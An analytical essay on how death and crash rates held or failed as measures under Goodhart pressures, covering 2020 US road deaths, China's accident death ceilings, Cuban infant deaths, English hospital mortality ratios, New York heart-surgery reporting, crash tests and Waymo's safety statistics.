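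How much worse the roads became depends on the denominator. The following figures come from Stewart and from NHTSA, except that the deaths per 1,000 crashes are worked out from the totals:

| Measure | 2019 | 2020 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 36,355 | 38,824 | +6.8% |
| Deaths per 100,000 people | 11.07 | 11.78 | +6.4% |
| Deaths per 100 million miles | 1.11 | 1.34 | +21% |
| Deaths per 1,000 reported crashes | 5.4 | 7.4 | +37% |
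| Injuries per 100 million miles | 84 | 79 | −6% |

In 2020, US road deaths per mile driven rose by a fifth, the largest yearly rise on record. Deaths per person rose by only 6%, because people drove less. Injuries per mile fell, so an official who wanted to claim that the roads were safer that year could have cited an accurate figure.

Reported crashes fell by 22%, twice as much as driving did. Drivers seem to have crashed less often per mile, but their crashes were deadlier. Some minor crashes may have gone unreported during the pandemic, which would exaggerate both changes, but underreporting can hardly explain the rise in deaths.

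In *2020 fatality data show increased traffic fatalities during pandemic*, NHTSA attributed the increase mainly to impaired driving, speeding and failure to wear a seat belt. Stewart's figures fit this. Deaths rose by 17% in crashes that involved speeding, by 14% in crashes with a drunk driver, and by 14% among people not wearing seat belts. They rose by 12% at night but by only 1.4% in daytime. Emptier roads probably contributed, since congestion keeps most drivers from speeding.

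Another possible explanation is that careful drivers stayed at home. Suppose careful drivers cover 80 million miles and cause 40 deaths, while reckless ones cover 20 million and cause 60. If the careful drivers halve their driving, they cause 20 deaths over 40 million miles. Deaths per million miles then rise from 1 to 1.33, although nobody drives worse. There is some sign of this, because the number of drivers aged 65 and over in fatal crashes fell by almost 10%, while the number of younger ones rose.

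But in this example, total deaths fall from 100 to 80. Careful drivers who stay at home can raise the rate per mile but not the number of deaths. Since that number rose in 2020, the people still on the roads must have driven more dangerously or driven more. Quarterly figures from NHTSA suggest the same. Between April and June, Americans drove about a quarter less than a year earlier, yet 9,164 people died, compared with 9,193 the year before.

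The change also lasted after traffic returned. Judging by NHTSA's figures, driving in 2021 was within about 4% of its 2019 level, but the death rate rose again, to 1.38 per 100 million miles. It didn't return to its 2019 level until 2025. If low traffic had been the only cause, the rate should have fallen as traffic returned, so some of the drivers who began speeding or drinking in 2020 may have kept doing so.

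This shows how a change of regime can break a relationship that looked reliable, though it wasn't a case of Goodhart's law, since nobody had reduced traffic to improve a safety score. Anyone who used miles driven as a surrogate for road deaths would have wrongly predicted thousands fewer deaths. In the new conditions, the count of deaths was still accurate, and the rate per mile still accurately measured how safely people could drive a mile.

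### The safest road is an empty one

The number of road deaths is the number of miles people drive multiplied by the deaths per mile:

deaths = miles × deaths per mile

A regulator can reduce road deaths by making each mile safer or by reducing the number of miles driven. Banning all travel would reduce deaths to zero, however badly people would have driven, but it would also stop them from getting to work. Such a ban is a *degenerate optimum*, a policy that gets the best possible score by removing the activity that made people care about the score.

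Measuring deaths per mile gives only partial protection against extreme policies. The rate is undefined if nobody drives, but a government could still report zero deaths per mile by allowing only one escorted lorry to drive slowly along an empty motorway. An aviation authority could similarly lower its crash rate by grounding every aircraft except the safest. A health ministry that cared only about infant deaths could discourage births among women whose babies were at high risk.

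No country has tried to eliminate road deaths by banning travel, most obviously because a ban would close most workplaces and leave shops without food. It would also kill people by stopping ambulances. Those deaths would be included in the all-cause death rate but not in the count of road deaths.

Political opposition would have stopped such a ban long before that. Even Helsinki's modest policy was contentious. The City Board had to vote on the 2019 speed limits, and Deputy Mayor Anni Sinnemäki said the decision was "not an easy one", though nobody had regretted it since, according to Transport for London. Heinz notes that people in many German cities argue constantly about losing parking spaces to bicycle lanes. Pasi Anteroinen, head of the Finnish Road Safety Council, considers public acceptance the bigger problem, Adevărul reports. Helsinki does plan to ban private cars from some busy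 streets near its central station from 2030, which is a small step toward an empty road, but people will still be able to get there by public transport or on foot.

Institutions also move slowly. Helsinki introduced its 40 km/h limit in 1987, tried 30 km/h on some streets in 1992, and extended the lower limit in 2004 and again in 2019. Before each extension, the city could see what had happened to injuries, and could have stopped if the roads had become more dangerous or people had found the limits unbearable. Making small changes over 32 years had much the same effect as following Garrabrant's advice to stop at familiar scores, though the city never adopted that advice.

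Finally, officials considered only a few options: speed limits, cameras, narrower streets and bicycle paths, most of which other cities had already tried. They did not search every policy that would lower the number of deaths for the one with the best score. They needed no written rule against emptying the city, because nobody would have taken that proposal seriously. A machine that searched through millions of policies would need such a rule, or some other way to identify what people would reject.

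Another obstacle, as the events of 2020 suggest, is that people who improve policy in small steps can miss a degenerate optimum because the steps toward it don't look promising. Driving fell by about a quarter that spring and deaths hardly changed, so an official who reduced traffic a little at a time to save lives might well have given up, even though deaths would certainly have been zero at zero miles. Someone who compares complete policies would find that optimum immediately.

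All these restraints come from the institutions, not from the death counts. The evidence on the extremal variant is therefore mixed. At extreme values, infant death rates remained valid measures of survival, and road death rates remained valid measures of safe travel, as did the rate of fatal airline accidents, which also cannot fall below zero. None of the three has been tested against extreme means of lowering it. The all-cause death rate also remained a valid measure of survival, and a rougher measure of healthy life. People have used extreme means to lower it only at some deathbeds, where it still measured survival correctly but was a poor guide to what the patients wanted.

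## Who had reason to falsify the counts, and did they?

A death rate can reveal a bad policy only if people record the deaths honestly, and many of those who record them would benefit from a lower number. When they lower it by altering records or turning away people who are likely to die, the failure is the adversarial variant of Goodhart's law. It is usually a cobra effect, because a government has tied money, promotion or reputation to the count.

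Bodies are hard to hide, but a death rate also depends on judgements about what killed someone, how ill they were beforehand, or whether a baby was born alive. Each of these judgements can change the rate while the number of dead stays the same. How well a death rate resists gaming therefore depends on who makes the judgements and what they stand to gain. Provincial officials in China controlled most of them, while carmakers control none in American crash tests.

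### China's ceilings on accidental deaths

The economist Raymond Fisman says in the American Economic Association's *Staying beneath the death ceiling* (2017) that workers in China in the early 2000s were more than ten times as likely to die on the job as workers in the United States or England. The central government had promoted provincial leaders largely for economic growth. In 2004, after several accidents that killed dozens of people, it began to judge them by safety too. It set a national target, such as cutting deaths by 10% a year, and divided it into "death ceilings" for the provinces. In Fisman's example, a leader with a ceiling of 1,300 could report 1,300 deaths without harming his career, but would probably miss out on promotion if he reported 1,301.

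Reported deaths fell by about 45% between 2005 and 2012, roughly as much as the ceilings required. In *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government*, Fisman and Wang (2017) compared each province's reported deaths with its ceiling. Accidents are partly luck, so even a careful leader can't ensure that a province with a ceiling of 1,300 has exactly 1,300 deaths. If deaths follow a Poisson distribution, a province that averages 1,300 will often be 36 above or below, and to be about 97% sure of staying under the ceiling, it needs an average of about 1,230. Honest reports should therefore scatter smoothly, with many well below the ceiling. Instead, the reports clustered at the ceiling and just under it, with a sharp break above. The break appeared in every category of accidental death but not in the figures for the first three quarters of the year, so officials seem to have made their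 adjustments as the year ended.

A leader close to his ceiling could also have closed the most dangerous mines in December, which would have saved lives. That may explain some of the bunching, but closing mines seems too imprecise to explain all of it. Fisman thinks officials reported the deaths but moved them into other categories, as Chicago police reportedly did when they recorded homicides as natural deaths. If a worker fell from a scaffold and died of pneumonia three weeks later, an official could similarly record the death as natural.

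The bunching is good evidence of manipulation near the ceiling, but it doesn't show how much of the 45% fall was false. A province with 1,340 real deaths and a ceiling of 1,300 has to reclassify only 40, or 3%. But the ceilings kept falling. If real deaths had stayed at 1,300 while the ceiling fell by 45%, officials would have had to reclassify 585 deaths a year by the end. Fisman and Wang also found that reported deaths fell further in provinces that gave municipal officials safety incentives. Those officials may have prevented more accidents, but they may also have had more opportunities to alter the records.

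The ceilings also covered road deaths, which China records through death registration as well as police reports. In 2011, Guoqing Hu, Timothy Baker and Susan Baker compared the two. The police figures showed the road death rate falling by about a quarter between 2002 and 2007, while death registration showed it rising slightly. The ceilings can't explain the whole gap, because part of it already existed in 2002, but the gap suggests that much of the reported progress was false. As measures of the safety of workers and travellers, the accident counts were *damaged*.

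### Stillbirths and infant deaths in Cuba

For much of this century, Cuba has reported between four and six infant deaths per 1,000 births, a rate similar to or lower than that of the United States. The economists Gilbert Berdine, Vincent Geloso and Benjamin Powell argued in 2018 that the reported rate is low partly because some deaths are misclassified. If a baby dies an hour after birth and the doctor records a late fetal death, the death isn't counted in the infant death rate. Cuban doctors have a reason to do this because they have targets for infant deaths and face penalties for missing them.

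Outsiders have no second set of Cuban records to check, so the three economists looked for an implausible pattern in the published ones. Many of the same problems kill babies shortly before birth and in the first week after it, and countries with few deaths of one kind tend to have few of the other. The comparison countries had between one and three late fetal deaths for every death in the first week, while Cuba had about six.

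Suppose a country reports 12 late fetal deaths and 2 first-week deaths per 1,000 births, a ratio of six. If the true ratio were three, those 14 deaths would split into 10.5 and 3.5, so doctors would have mislabelled 1.5 infant deaths per 1,000 as fetal deaths. If the true ratio were one, the split would be 7 and 7, and they would have mislabelled 5. Correcting for this would raise an infant death rate of 5.8 to 7.3 or 10.8. Berdine and his co-authors adjusted Cuba's rate from about 5.8 to between 7.5 and 11.2.

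This estimate assumes that Cuba's true ratio resembles other countries', which may not be the case. Cuban doctors screen pregnancies intensively and abortion is common, so some pregnancies are ended that elsewhere would produce babies with fatal malformations who die in their first week. A country with good wards for newborns but poorer care late in pregnancy would also have a high ratio without any false records. Countries also differ in the weight or week of pregnancy from which they count a fetal death. Even the highest estimate would leave Cuba below the Latin American average at the time.

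The critics reply that doctors under pressure to meet a target may push women into having abortions. That would be a real harm, but it would not falsify the records.

The count is probably *damaged* as a measure of infant survival, but nobody outside Cuba can say with confidence by how much. Someone with access to delivery notes could determine how many deaths doctors mislabelled. A ministry could easily remove the incentive to relabel deaths by judging doctors on the sum of late fetal and first-week deaths. In the example, that sum is 14 whichever label the doctor chooses.

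### Palliative care in English hospitals

Nobody has to touch the deaths at all if the score also depends on how many deaths to expect. In 2001, a company called Dr Foster began publishing a standardised death ratio for English hospitals:

ratio = 100 × actual deaths / expected deaths

A mortality ratio above 100 means that more of a hospital's patients died than a statistical model predicts from their age, diagnosis and other characteristics. One of those characteristics was whether the patient was receiving palliative care, which aims at comfort rather than cure. The adjustment was reasonable, since a hospital shouldn't look dangerous for admitting people who are already dying. But the hospital's own staff decided which patients to code as palliative.

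Suppose 1,000 patients die in a hospital with 900 predicted deaths, giving a ratio of 111. The staff then code 200 more patients as palliative, which raises each one's predicted chance of death from 20% to 60%. Predicted deaths rise by 80, to 980, and the ratio falls to 102, although the number of actual deaths is still 1,000.

In the mid-2000s, English hospitals used the palliative code for only a small percentage of the patients who died. By 2011–12 they used it for just under a fifth, and by 2019 for more than a third. During that period, a high death ratio became a more serious matter for hospitals, after one helped to prompt an official investigation of Stafford Hospital, whose findings became a national scandal. But hospitals also expanded their palliative care in those years, and national guidance on when to use the code changed. Some hospitals that began coding more patients were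 probably correcting an old omission, and clerks who followed the new guidance weren't gaming the ratio. The national trend doesn't show how much of the increase came from each of these causes.

The statisticians also re-estimated the model from national data over time. If every hospital codes more patients as palliative, the code predicts death less strongly, and each use of it lowers a hospital's adjusted death rate by less. A hospital gains only by using the code more than others do, which makes hospitals that apply it strictly look worse.

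In 2011, the health service introduced a second ratio that ignores the palliative code, so hospitals can't improve it by coding more patients as palliative. It also counts deaths within 30 days of discharge, using the national death register, so sending dying patients home doesn't improve it either. But hospitals still record the diagnoses used to calculate expected deaths, and ignoring the palliative code brought back the original unfairness to hospitals that care for many dying people.

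### New York's death rates for heart surgery

New York is the most closely studied case. *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery* (Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues, 2026) describes the state as the first to require public reporting of heart surgery results. It began collecting data on bypass operations in 1989 and published hospitals' death rates from December 1990, later adding surgeons' rates. Apart from the role of chance in small numbers, the published rates had two weaknesses. Hospitals reported how ill their own patients were, and surgeons could choose whom to operate on.

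The first results were impressive. Hannan and colleagues (1994) examined all 57,187 patients who had a bypass operation and no other heart surgery at New York's 30 bypass hospitals between 1989 and 1992. The last row of this table follows from the other two, because a risk-adjusted rate is the actual rate divided by how ill the patients were compared with the average:

| | 1989 | 1992 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
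| Actual death rate | 3.52% | 2.78% | −21% |
| Risk-adjusted death rate | 4.17% | 2.45% | −41% |
| Recorded severity (average = 1) | 0.84 | 1.13 | +34% |

About half of the celebrated 41% fall therefore depends on the claim that patients in 1992 were much sicker than patients in 1989. In a 1995 assessment of the state's system, Jesse Green and Neil Wintfeld found that hospitals had begun to report several risk factors far more often. For example, the share of bypass patients recorded as having chronic lung disease rose from about 7% to about 17% in two years. Patients' lungs can't have deteriorated that fast across a whole state. Some hospitals may have exaggerated, and others may have started recording a condition they used to leave out. Either way, the increased reporting made surgeons look better without helping patients.

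Hannan and colleagues answered doubts about their model by comparing predicted with actual deaths at ten levels of severity, and the two matched. But this shows only that patients with more recorded risk factors died more often. The model could pass this test even if hospitals recorded more risk factors for the same kind of patient each year.

The choice of patients could explain the 21% fall in the actual death rate, but recording habits can't. Suppose there are 1,000 patients with mild heart disease and 1,000 with severe disease. With the operation, 2% of the mild patients and 8% of the severe patients die. Without it, 15% of the severe patients die. If surgeons operate on everyone, 100 patients die, and the published death rate is 5%. If they refuse half of the severe patients, 60 of the 1,500 they operate on die, and the published rate falls to 4%. But 75 of the 500 they refused also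 die, so total deaths rise from 100 to 135.

If the state could adjust perfectly for risk, refusing sick patients wouldn't improve a surgeon's score, because his expected deaths would fall too. Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, give three reasons why a surgeon might still benefit from refusing them. A surgeon examining a patient can see things that the state's database omits, such as how severe the patient's diabetes is. A mediocre surgeon may also prefer easy cases because almost all surgeons do well on them, which makes him hard to tell from an excellent one. And sick patients' results are less predictable, so a surgeon who fears a terrible year more than he values a very good one will avoid them.

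To test whether surgeons had behaved this way, Dranove and colleagues needed a measure of illness that hospitals couldn't adjust. They used Medicare's hospital bills for the year before the operation or heart attack, assuming that sicker people had spent more time in hospital. In New York and Pennsylvania, which had adopted a similar system, elderly bypass patients' average hospital spending in the previous year fell by 7% between 1990 and 1994. In the rest of the country it hardly changed. Among elderly heart attack patients, whom hospitals can't easily turn away, it rose by 8–9% in both groups of states. After adjusting for other differences, they estimated that publishing death rates had made the patients who received bypasses 3.7–5.3% healthier by this measure.

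The bills therefore suggest that patients were getting healthier, whereas the hospitals' own records showed them getting sicker. The two sources cover different ages, years and places, and past spending is only a rough guide to the risk of an operation. But only the hospitals' records came from people who wanted a better score.

The same study followed heart attack patients for a year, whether or not they had surgery, so that its count included patients whom surgeons refused. Bypass operations became slightly more common, but only among healthier patients. Sicker patients (those who had been in hospital in the year before their heart attack) had fewer angioplasties, which open a blocked artery with a small balloon. Their rate of readmission for heart failure rose by about two percentage points, from 9.4%, and their rate of repeat heart attacks rose by about half a point, from 5.5%. Their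 death rate rose by 0.8 points in one version of the analysis but did not change significantly in another.

Dranove and colleagues found that deaths within a year fell by about one percentage point among patients who had a bypass, the only patients earlier researchers had looked at. Among all heart attack patients, deaths did not fall and may have risen. The measure improved while the goal didn't, as in the imaginary example. Manheim and Garrabrant would call this a *non-causal cobra effect*, since a surgeon who responds to the reward by choosing different patients hasn't changed any patient's health.

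In a survey that Dranove and colleagues cite, 63% of heart surgeons said that published death rates had led them to accept only healthier candidates, and 59% of cardiologists said it had become harder to find a surgeon for severely ill patients. *Association between Public Reporting of Outcomes and the Use of Mechanical Circulatory Support* found that patients whose hearts suddenly could not pump enough blood were less likely to get a mechanical pump in states that published results. The study's data end in 2011, and hospitals may have miscoded some cases.

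### The case for New York's programme

Other evidence is more favourable. California Healthline's *CARDIAC CARE* reports that, among Medicare patients, deaths after bypass surgery fell by 33% in New York, compared with 19% nationwide. By 1992, the state had the lowest risk-adjusted death rate in the country. The share of patients who left the state had also gone down, although some critics had suspected its surgeons of sending their riskiest patients elsewhere. Hannan's later study, *Provider profiling and quality improvement efforts in coronary artery bypass graft surgery*, found that risk-adjusted deaths also fell significantly between 1994 and 1999 in New Jersey, the only region to start a reporting programme in those years.

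The programme could also plausibly have saved lives by leading poor surgeons to give up bypass surgery. After one set of results came out, 20% of the surgeons in the worst-rated quarter stopped doing bypass operations, compared with 5% of the others, according to MDedge. If the lowest-rated surgeons really were worse, patients benefited even if the surgeons who stayed didn't improve. The ratings did contain some information about surgeons' quality. The risk-adjusted death rate was 1.58% for patients of surgeons in the top tenth and 3.20% for patients of those in the bottom tenth.

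But deaths after cardiac surgery also fell in Massachusetts, which had no statewide reporting. *Statewide quality improvement initiatives and mortality after cardiac surgery* found that the decline there was similar to New York's. *The impact of Public Reporting on clinical outcomes* cites a finding that deaths in Cleveland, where hospitals published death rates for several illnesses, fell no faster than in the rest of the state.

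Most of the favourable studies also counted only people who had the operation, so they can't address the objection about people who didn't. Dranove and colleagues' design is better on this point, but only two states published results, so anything else that changed heart care there at the same time would look like an effect of the programme. When Dranove and colleagues used only three neighbouring states for comparison, they still found harm to sicker patients, but the rise in spending was no longer statistically significant. They warn that they measured at most the first four years and that the long-run benefits could be large. They already found some benefit, since sicker heart attack patients increasingly went to teaching hospitals, which are probably better at treating them.

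The published rate probably encouraged better surgery, and patients could learn something from it. But it was *damaged* as a measure of survival among everyone with serious heart disease, at least in those early years, because a surgeon could improve it by not operating on the sickest patients. California and Wisconsin published death rates by illness instead of by operation, so a hospital couldn't remove a heart attack patient from the count by refusing to operate on him. Dranove and colleagues found no robust sign that doctors there avoided sick patients, though those reports also used cruder data and surgeons may have worried less about them.

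### Crash tests on the driver's side

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, crashes cars and publishes ratings. Insurers pay when people get hurt, so they have no reason to overrate a dangerous car. The institute's engineers also take the measurements themselves. In 2012 the institute introduced a test in which the driver's-side quarter of the car's front hits a rigid barrier at 40 mph. Many cars did badly because the barrier missed the main structures that absorb a crash, and carmakers redesigned the cars.

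In 2016, the institute took seven small SUVs that had earned its top rating in this test and crashed them on the passenger's side. Only one protected the passenger well enough to earn the same rating. In a Toyota RAV4, the barrier pushed 13 inches further into the passenger's side than it had into the driver's. The driver's protection was real, since a crash against a solid barrier can't be faked. But people who bought the car for its rating probably assumed the rating covered both front seats.

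This could be a causal failure or a cobra effect, depending on why Toyota used the test. If its engineers wanted to make the car as safe as possible and used the test to judge their progress, they were regulators in the taxonomy's sense. The failure was then causal, because strengthening one corner of the car raised their measure without improving passenger safety. If Toyota mainly wanted the rating for its advertisements, it was an agent responding to the institute's incentive, and the failure was a cobra effect.

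The second description closely fits Manheim and Garrabrant's model, in which the agent exploits something that had never varied before. Carmakers had generally built the two sides of a car alike, so a test of one side was a fair guide to the other until the test gave them a reason to build the sides differently. Nobody outside the companies knows the engineers' motives, and passengers faced the same risk whatever those were, so both labels can apply.

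Throughout this period, the federal census of fatal crashes recorded who died and where they were sitting, and carmakers had no way to alter those records. A car that protected drivers better than passengers would eventually have shown up in the data, whatever its rating. But any one model has few fatal frontal crashes in a year, so researchers might have needed many years to see a difference that the institute found by crashing seven cars. The institute began rating the passenger's side in 2017, which repaired the measure for both front seats.

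### What protected the counts that held

Only in the crash test did the people being judged have no part in recording the results, and it still went wrong. An independent recorder can prevent false entries but can't ensure that the right thing is measured. In China and Cuba, the people at risk of punishment could change the records. In England they could change the number of expected deaths, and in New York they could also choose who was counted.

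Deaths on American roads were recorded independently and defined broadly. Federal officials wanted good news, but they had to count deaths from state records, which rest partly on reports from coroners and police officers, few of whom gain anything from a lower national total. The statistics include reckless and frail people like anyone else, and a carmaker can't exclude certain drivers from them the way a surgeon can turn down a patient.

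A crashed airliner is hard to conceal or reclassify. The all-cause death rate counts deaths regardless of cause, so it would not change if a Chinese official recorded a miner's accidental death as pneumonia.

People with conflicting interests also keep separate records of many deaths. A pension scheme saves money by learning of a death, while a life insurer requires proof of it before paying. An official who wanted to remove an adult's death from all these records would need the family's help, but the family may need a death certificate to inherit the house. A newborn who dies within an hour has no pension, life insurance or property, and often no birth certificate yet, so deaths on the first day of life are easier to omit, even in countries with excellent registers.

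In many countries, a doctor who knowingly falsifies a death certificate commits a crime, which discourages people from hiding deaths. China's ceilings and Cuba's targets instead penalized high counts, which gave people a reason to hide deaths. A government that punishes bad results needs to make lying about them riskier than reporting them.

The American all-cause and road death rates and the worldwide rate of fatal airline accidents *held* against the adversarial variant as measures of survival and safe travel. So did the American infant death rate, though its fall among older babies is better protected from falsification than its fall among newborns. But national officials were under only mild pressure, so these measures may have held partly because there was little temptation to falsify them.

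David Manheim's later advice in *Building less-flawed metrics* (2023) largely fits these cases. He tells designers to ask who can change the data and whether cheating would benefit them. He also recommends *pre-gaming*, or imagining how people will exploit a measure before adopting it. An hour of pre-gaming might have led New York to ask what would happen to the patients surgeons refused, and the crash testers to ask about the other seat. Manheim also warns that a measurement system can fail in a new way if the people who run it are judged by the results, as China's provincial leaders were.

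Manheim suggests combining several measures, since a trick that improves one may not improve the others. But he adds that this doesn't help if the same trick works on all of them. In China, a second count of accidents from the same provincial office would have been useless, while death registration was valuable because other people had compiled it. He also discusses secrecy and randomness. Crash testers could toss a coin to decide which side of each new car to hit, so carmakers would have to strengthen both. Secrecy would help less with death rates, because everyone already knows the aim is fewer deaths.

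The exception is his advice to limit maximization, for example by using a measure to set a standard instead of rewarding ever better scores. China's ceilings on deaths were such a standard. Under a ceiling of 1,300, a leader gained a great deal by going from 1,301 deaths to 1,300 but little by going from 1,300 to 1,250, and the false reports appeared at the ceiling. If the penalty had instead risen slightly with each death, leaders would have had no more reason to hide the 1,301st than any other. But they would have had a weaker temptation to hide every death, so outside recorders would have been just as necessary.

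Outside recorders have a drawback too, because they know less about the patients. A clerk in a state office can confirm that a patient died, but the surgeon knows best how ill that patient was beforehand, which any fair comparison of surgeons must take into account. Manheim notes that administrative data can sometimes be as useful as clinical data for understanding risk. Dranove and colleagues, for example, used old hospital bills. These were less detailed than a surgeon's notes, but hospitals had written them for another purpose, before anyone could have known that they would affect a surgeon's reputation. If New York had based its official risk adjustment on the same bills, hospitals would have had a reason to start inflating those as well.

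## What happens when crash rates are used to judge automated drivers?

Driverless taxis are the closest existing test of whether these measures also work for AI, because regulators, insurers and journalists judge a machine-learned driver by how often it crashes. Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs about 4,000 driverless taxis in more than ten American cities and hopes its safety figures will persuade reluctant officials elsewhere, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026).

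The raw number of crashes is little help in judging automated drivers. Infobae counts 797 in six months of federal reports, but Waymo has to report contacts that a human driver would never mention to the police. In 41% of its reported collisions with vehicles or objects, the impact changed each vehicle's velocity by less than 1 mph. A fair judgement needs a count of comparable human crashes.

### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

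By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compares their crashes, whoever was at fault, with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas:

| Type of crash | Waymo | Expected for human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
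| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |

The counts follow from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes, and the intervals from the Poisson distribution. The intervals account for chance variation in Waymo's crashes but not for errors in the human benchmark.

Waymo's researchers published a peer-reviewed comparison in Traffic Injury Prevention in 2025, after 56.7 million miles. Waymo's summary gives 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians, 82% fewer with cyclists and 96% fewer at intersections. At 271.3 million miles, the figures are 93%, 86% and 96%.

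Waymo builds its human benchmark by dividing the number of vehicles in police-reported crashes by the miles people drive, counting only passenger vehicles and leaving out freeways. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its own cars drive most. The benchmark depends heavily on location. For injury crashes, it is 1.95 per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco.

NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police, so Waymo counts every 68 reported crashes as 100 in its human benchmark for injury crashes. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't adjust its benchmarks for airbag deployments or serious injuries in this way, so overestimating unreported crashes can't explain those two results.

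The benchmark must also count crashed vehicles, not crashes. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. Together they have had one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one in 100. A taxi that drives 100 miles and hits someone else's car has the same rate as each of those drivers, but it would look twice as dangerous if it were compared with the rate of one crash per 200 miles.

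Some critics object that the average human driver is a low bar, because the average includes old cars and distracted drivers. Infobae reports that they think Waymo's advantage mostly shows how well automatic emergency braking works. Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re tested part of this objection in a study of insurance claims. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). For every 100 claims from drivers in general, those figures imply about 80 from drivers of the newest cars and 8 from Waymo, so newer cars explain only a small part of the gap.

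But drivers of new cars can still be drunk or tired. Waymo says it can't calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

### The insurers' comparison

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes the institute's own study. Its researchers read the federal reports for 2021–2024 and removed duplicates and incidents that weren't real crashes on public roads. For each remaining crash, they judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. An opened airbag made a crash reportable, for example, but a complaint of pain from someone who then left the scene did not.

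Of 736 crashes, 22% were judged reportable. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these in about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same places and years, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The reduction is 68%, with an interval of roughly 60% to 76%, counting only chance variation in the 64 crashes. For injury crashes alone, the reduction is 81%, almost the same as Waymo's own figure.

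The two studies are less independent than that agreement suggests, because both use the companies' crash reports and the mileage that Waymo supplies. Insurance claims are a better check, because people whose cars are damaged by a taxi gain by reporting it and have no reason to help Waymo's statistics.

IIHS also had to rely on the companies' own descriptions of the crashes. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to apply a similar standard to the reports and found that the descriptions often omit details. In 512 cases the company had named a police agency elsewhere on the form, but the model classified 240 of those crashes as not reportable, nearly always because the description didn't mention the police. If IIHS's researchers missed a third of the reportable crashes in this way, Waymo's true count would be 96, and its rate would still be 53% below the human rate.

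### How many miles would show that fewer people die?

Deaths are much rarer than injuries, so comparing them takes far more miles. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, calculated for the research organisation RAND how far automated cars would have to drive to prove themselves. Suppose that cars kill p people per mile. The probability of driving n miles without a death is then (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. To be 95% confident that a deathless fleet's true rate is below p, that probability must be no more than 5%, which requires

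n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

*The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports that automated cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher than the human rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not show that automated cars were safe enough to release. Waymo has now driven about the required distance, and probably passed 275 million miles in July 2026. It drove most of those miles as a commercial taxi service, so the public had accepted the risk before the evidence was available.

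The calculation also assumes that nobody dies. *Data*, an article on a Tucson news site, describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car and fell into the road. Another car then hit the motorcyclist, who died. With one death, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles. This death could be left out because the Waymo car seems not to have caused it, but similar deaths would then have to be left out of the human rate, which would lower the rate that automated drivers have to beat.

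Passing this test would show only that Waymo's cars kill no more people per mile than the average driver. A fleet would need to drive more than 10 billion miles to have an 80% chance of detecting a death rate 20% lower than the human one. Waymo acknowledges that it has too few miles to assess deaths separately, and its total combines miles driven by many software versions. If an update introduced a fault, the miles driven before it would make the fleet look safer than it was.

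The regressional variant is a danger when people pick out the best results. Waymo's comparison shows a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about 1.9 such crashes over that distance, and an equally dangerous fleet would have had none 15% of the time. The Los Angeles result is much stronger evidence, because human drivers would have had about ten such crashes there, and an equally dangerous fleet would have had none only about once in 20,000 times. Austin was the only city where IIHS found Waymo doing worse than human drivers, by 4%, and that result is also based on few crashes.

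Waymo could also have begun publicizing its safety after a lucky period. If so, its later results should look worse, just as those at camera sites looked better after an unlucky period. Waymo added about 100 million miles between its editions for December 2025 and June 2026. Subtracting the earlier totals from the later ones gives about 61 injury crashes over those miles, 83% fewer than the roughly 358 the benchmark predicts. The number of serious-injury crashes stayed at three but may still rise, because Waymo classes a case as "unknown" until it obtains the police report. The injury crash rate *held* against the regressional variant as a measure of how often people get hurt, but the death rate is *untested* as a guide to how many people these cars will kill.

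### Freeways, snow and new cities

The comparison covers surface streets in five warm areas. Waymo notes that its cities had no appreciable snowfall, and it couldn't adjust for time of day, although people crash more often late at night. Quartz (2026) adds that the cars drive only on roads mapped in advance. Using the 82% to predict results on an icy motorway in Minnesota would mean applying it outside the conditions in which it was measured.

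Some evidence suggests that the results carry over to new places. Atlanta joined the comparison in 2026, and injury crashes there were 87% below the human benchmark, though Atlanta's streets differ only modestly from Austin's. Freeways have proved harder. In May 2026, Waymo stopped using them in Phoenix and other cities because of problems around construction sites. The crash rate hadn't shown this danger in Phoenix, where federal data listed no Waymo crash related to freeway construction, according to *Data*.

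The cars in a fleet also share much of their software, so a single fault could cause many of them to misjudge icy bends on the same morning, whereas when one person misjudges a bend, other people may still take it safely. Crashes would then come in clusters, and the Poisson intervals would be too narrow. Injury rates in the familiar cities are weak evidence of how likely this is, so the extremal variant is *untested*.

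### Rear-end crashes and empty cars

A lower crash rate could also mislead if automated cars changed who gets hurt without making travel safer. A cautious car that brakes unexpectedly might avoid hitting anyone but cause the driver behind to hit it. One sign of this is that rear-end crashes make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes but only about a sixth of those in the human benchmark.

Jang compared the mix of crash types across all the companies that report to NHTSA. In the more serious rear-end crashes, the automated car hit the vehicle ahead about once for every eight times another vehicle hit it from behind (a ratio of 0.121, with an interval of 0.05 to 0.23). Among human drivers, the ratio is one. The difference could mean that automated cars rarely hit anyone or that other drivers hit them unusually often, and we can't tell which from the mix of crashes alone.

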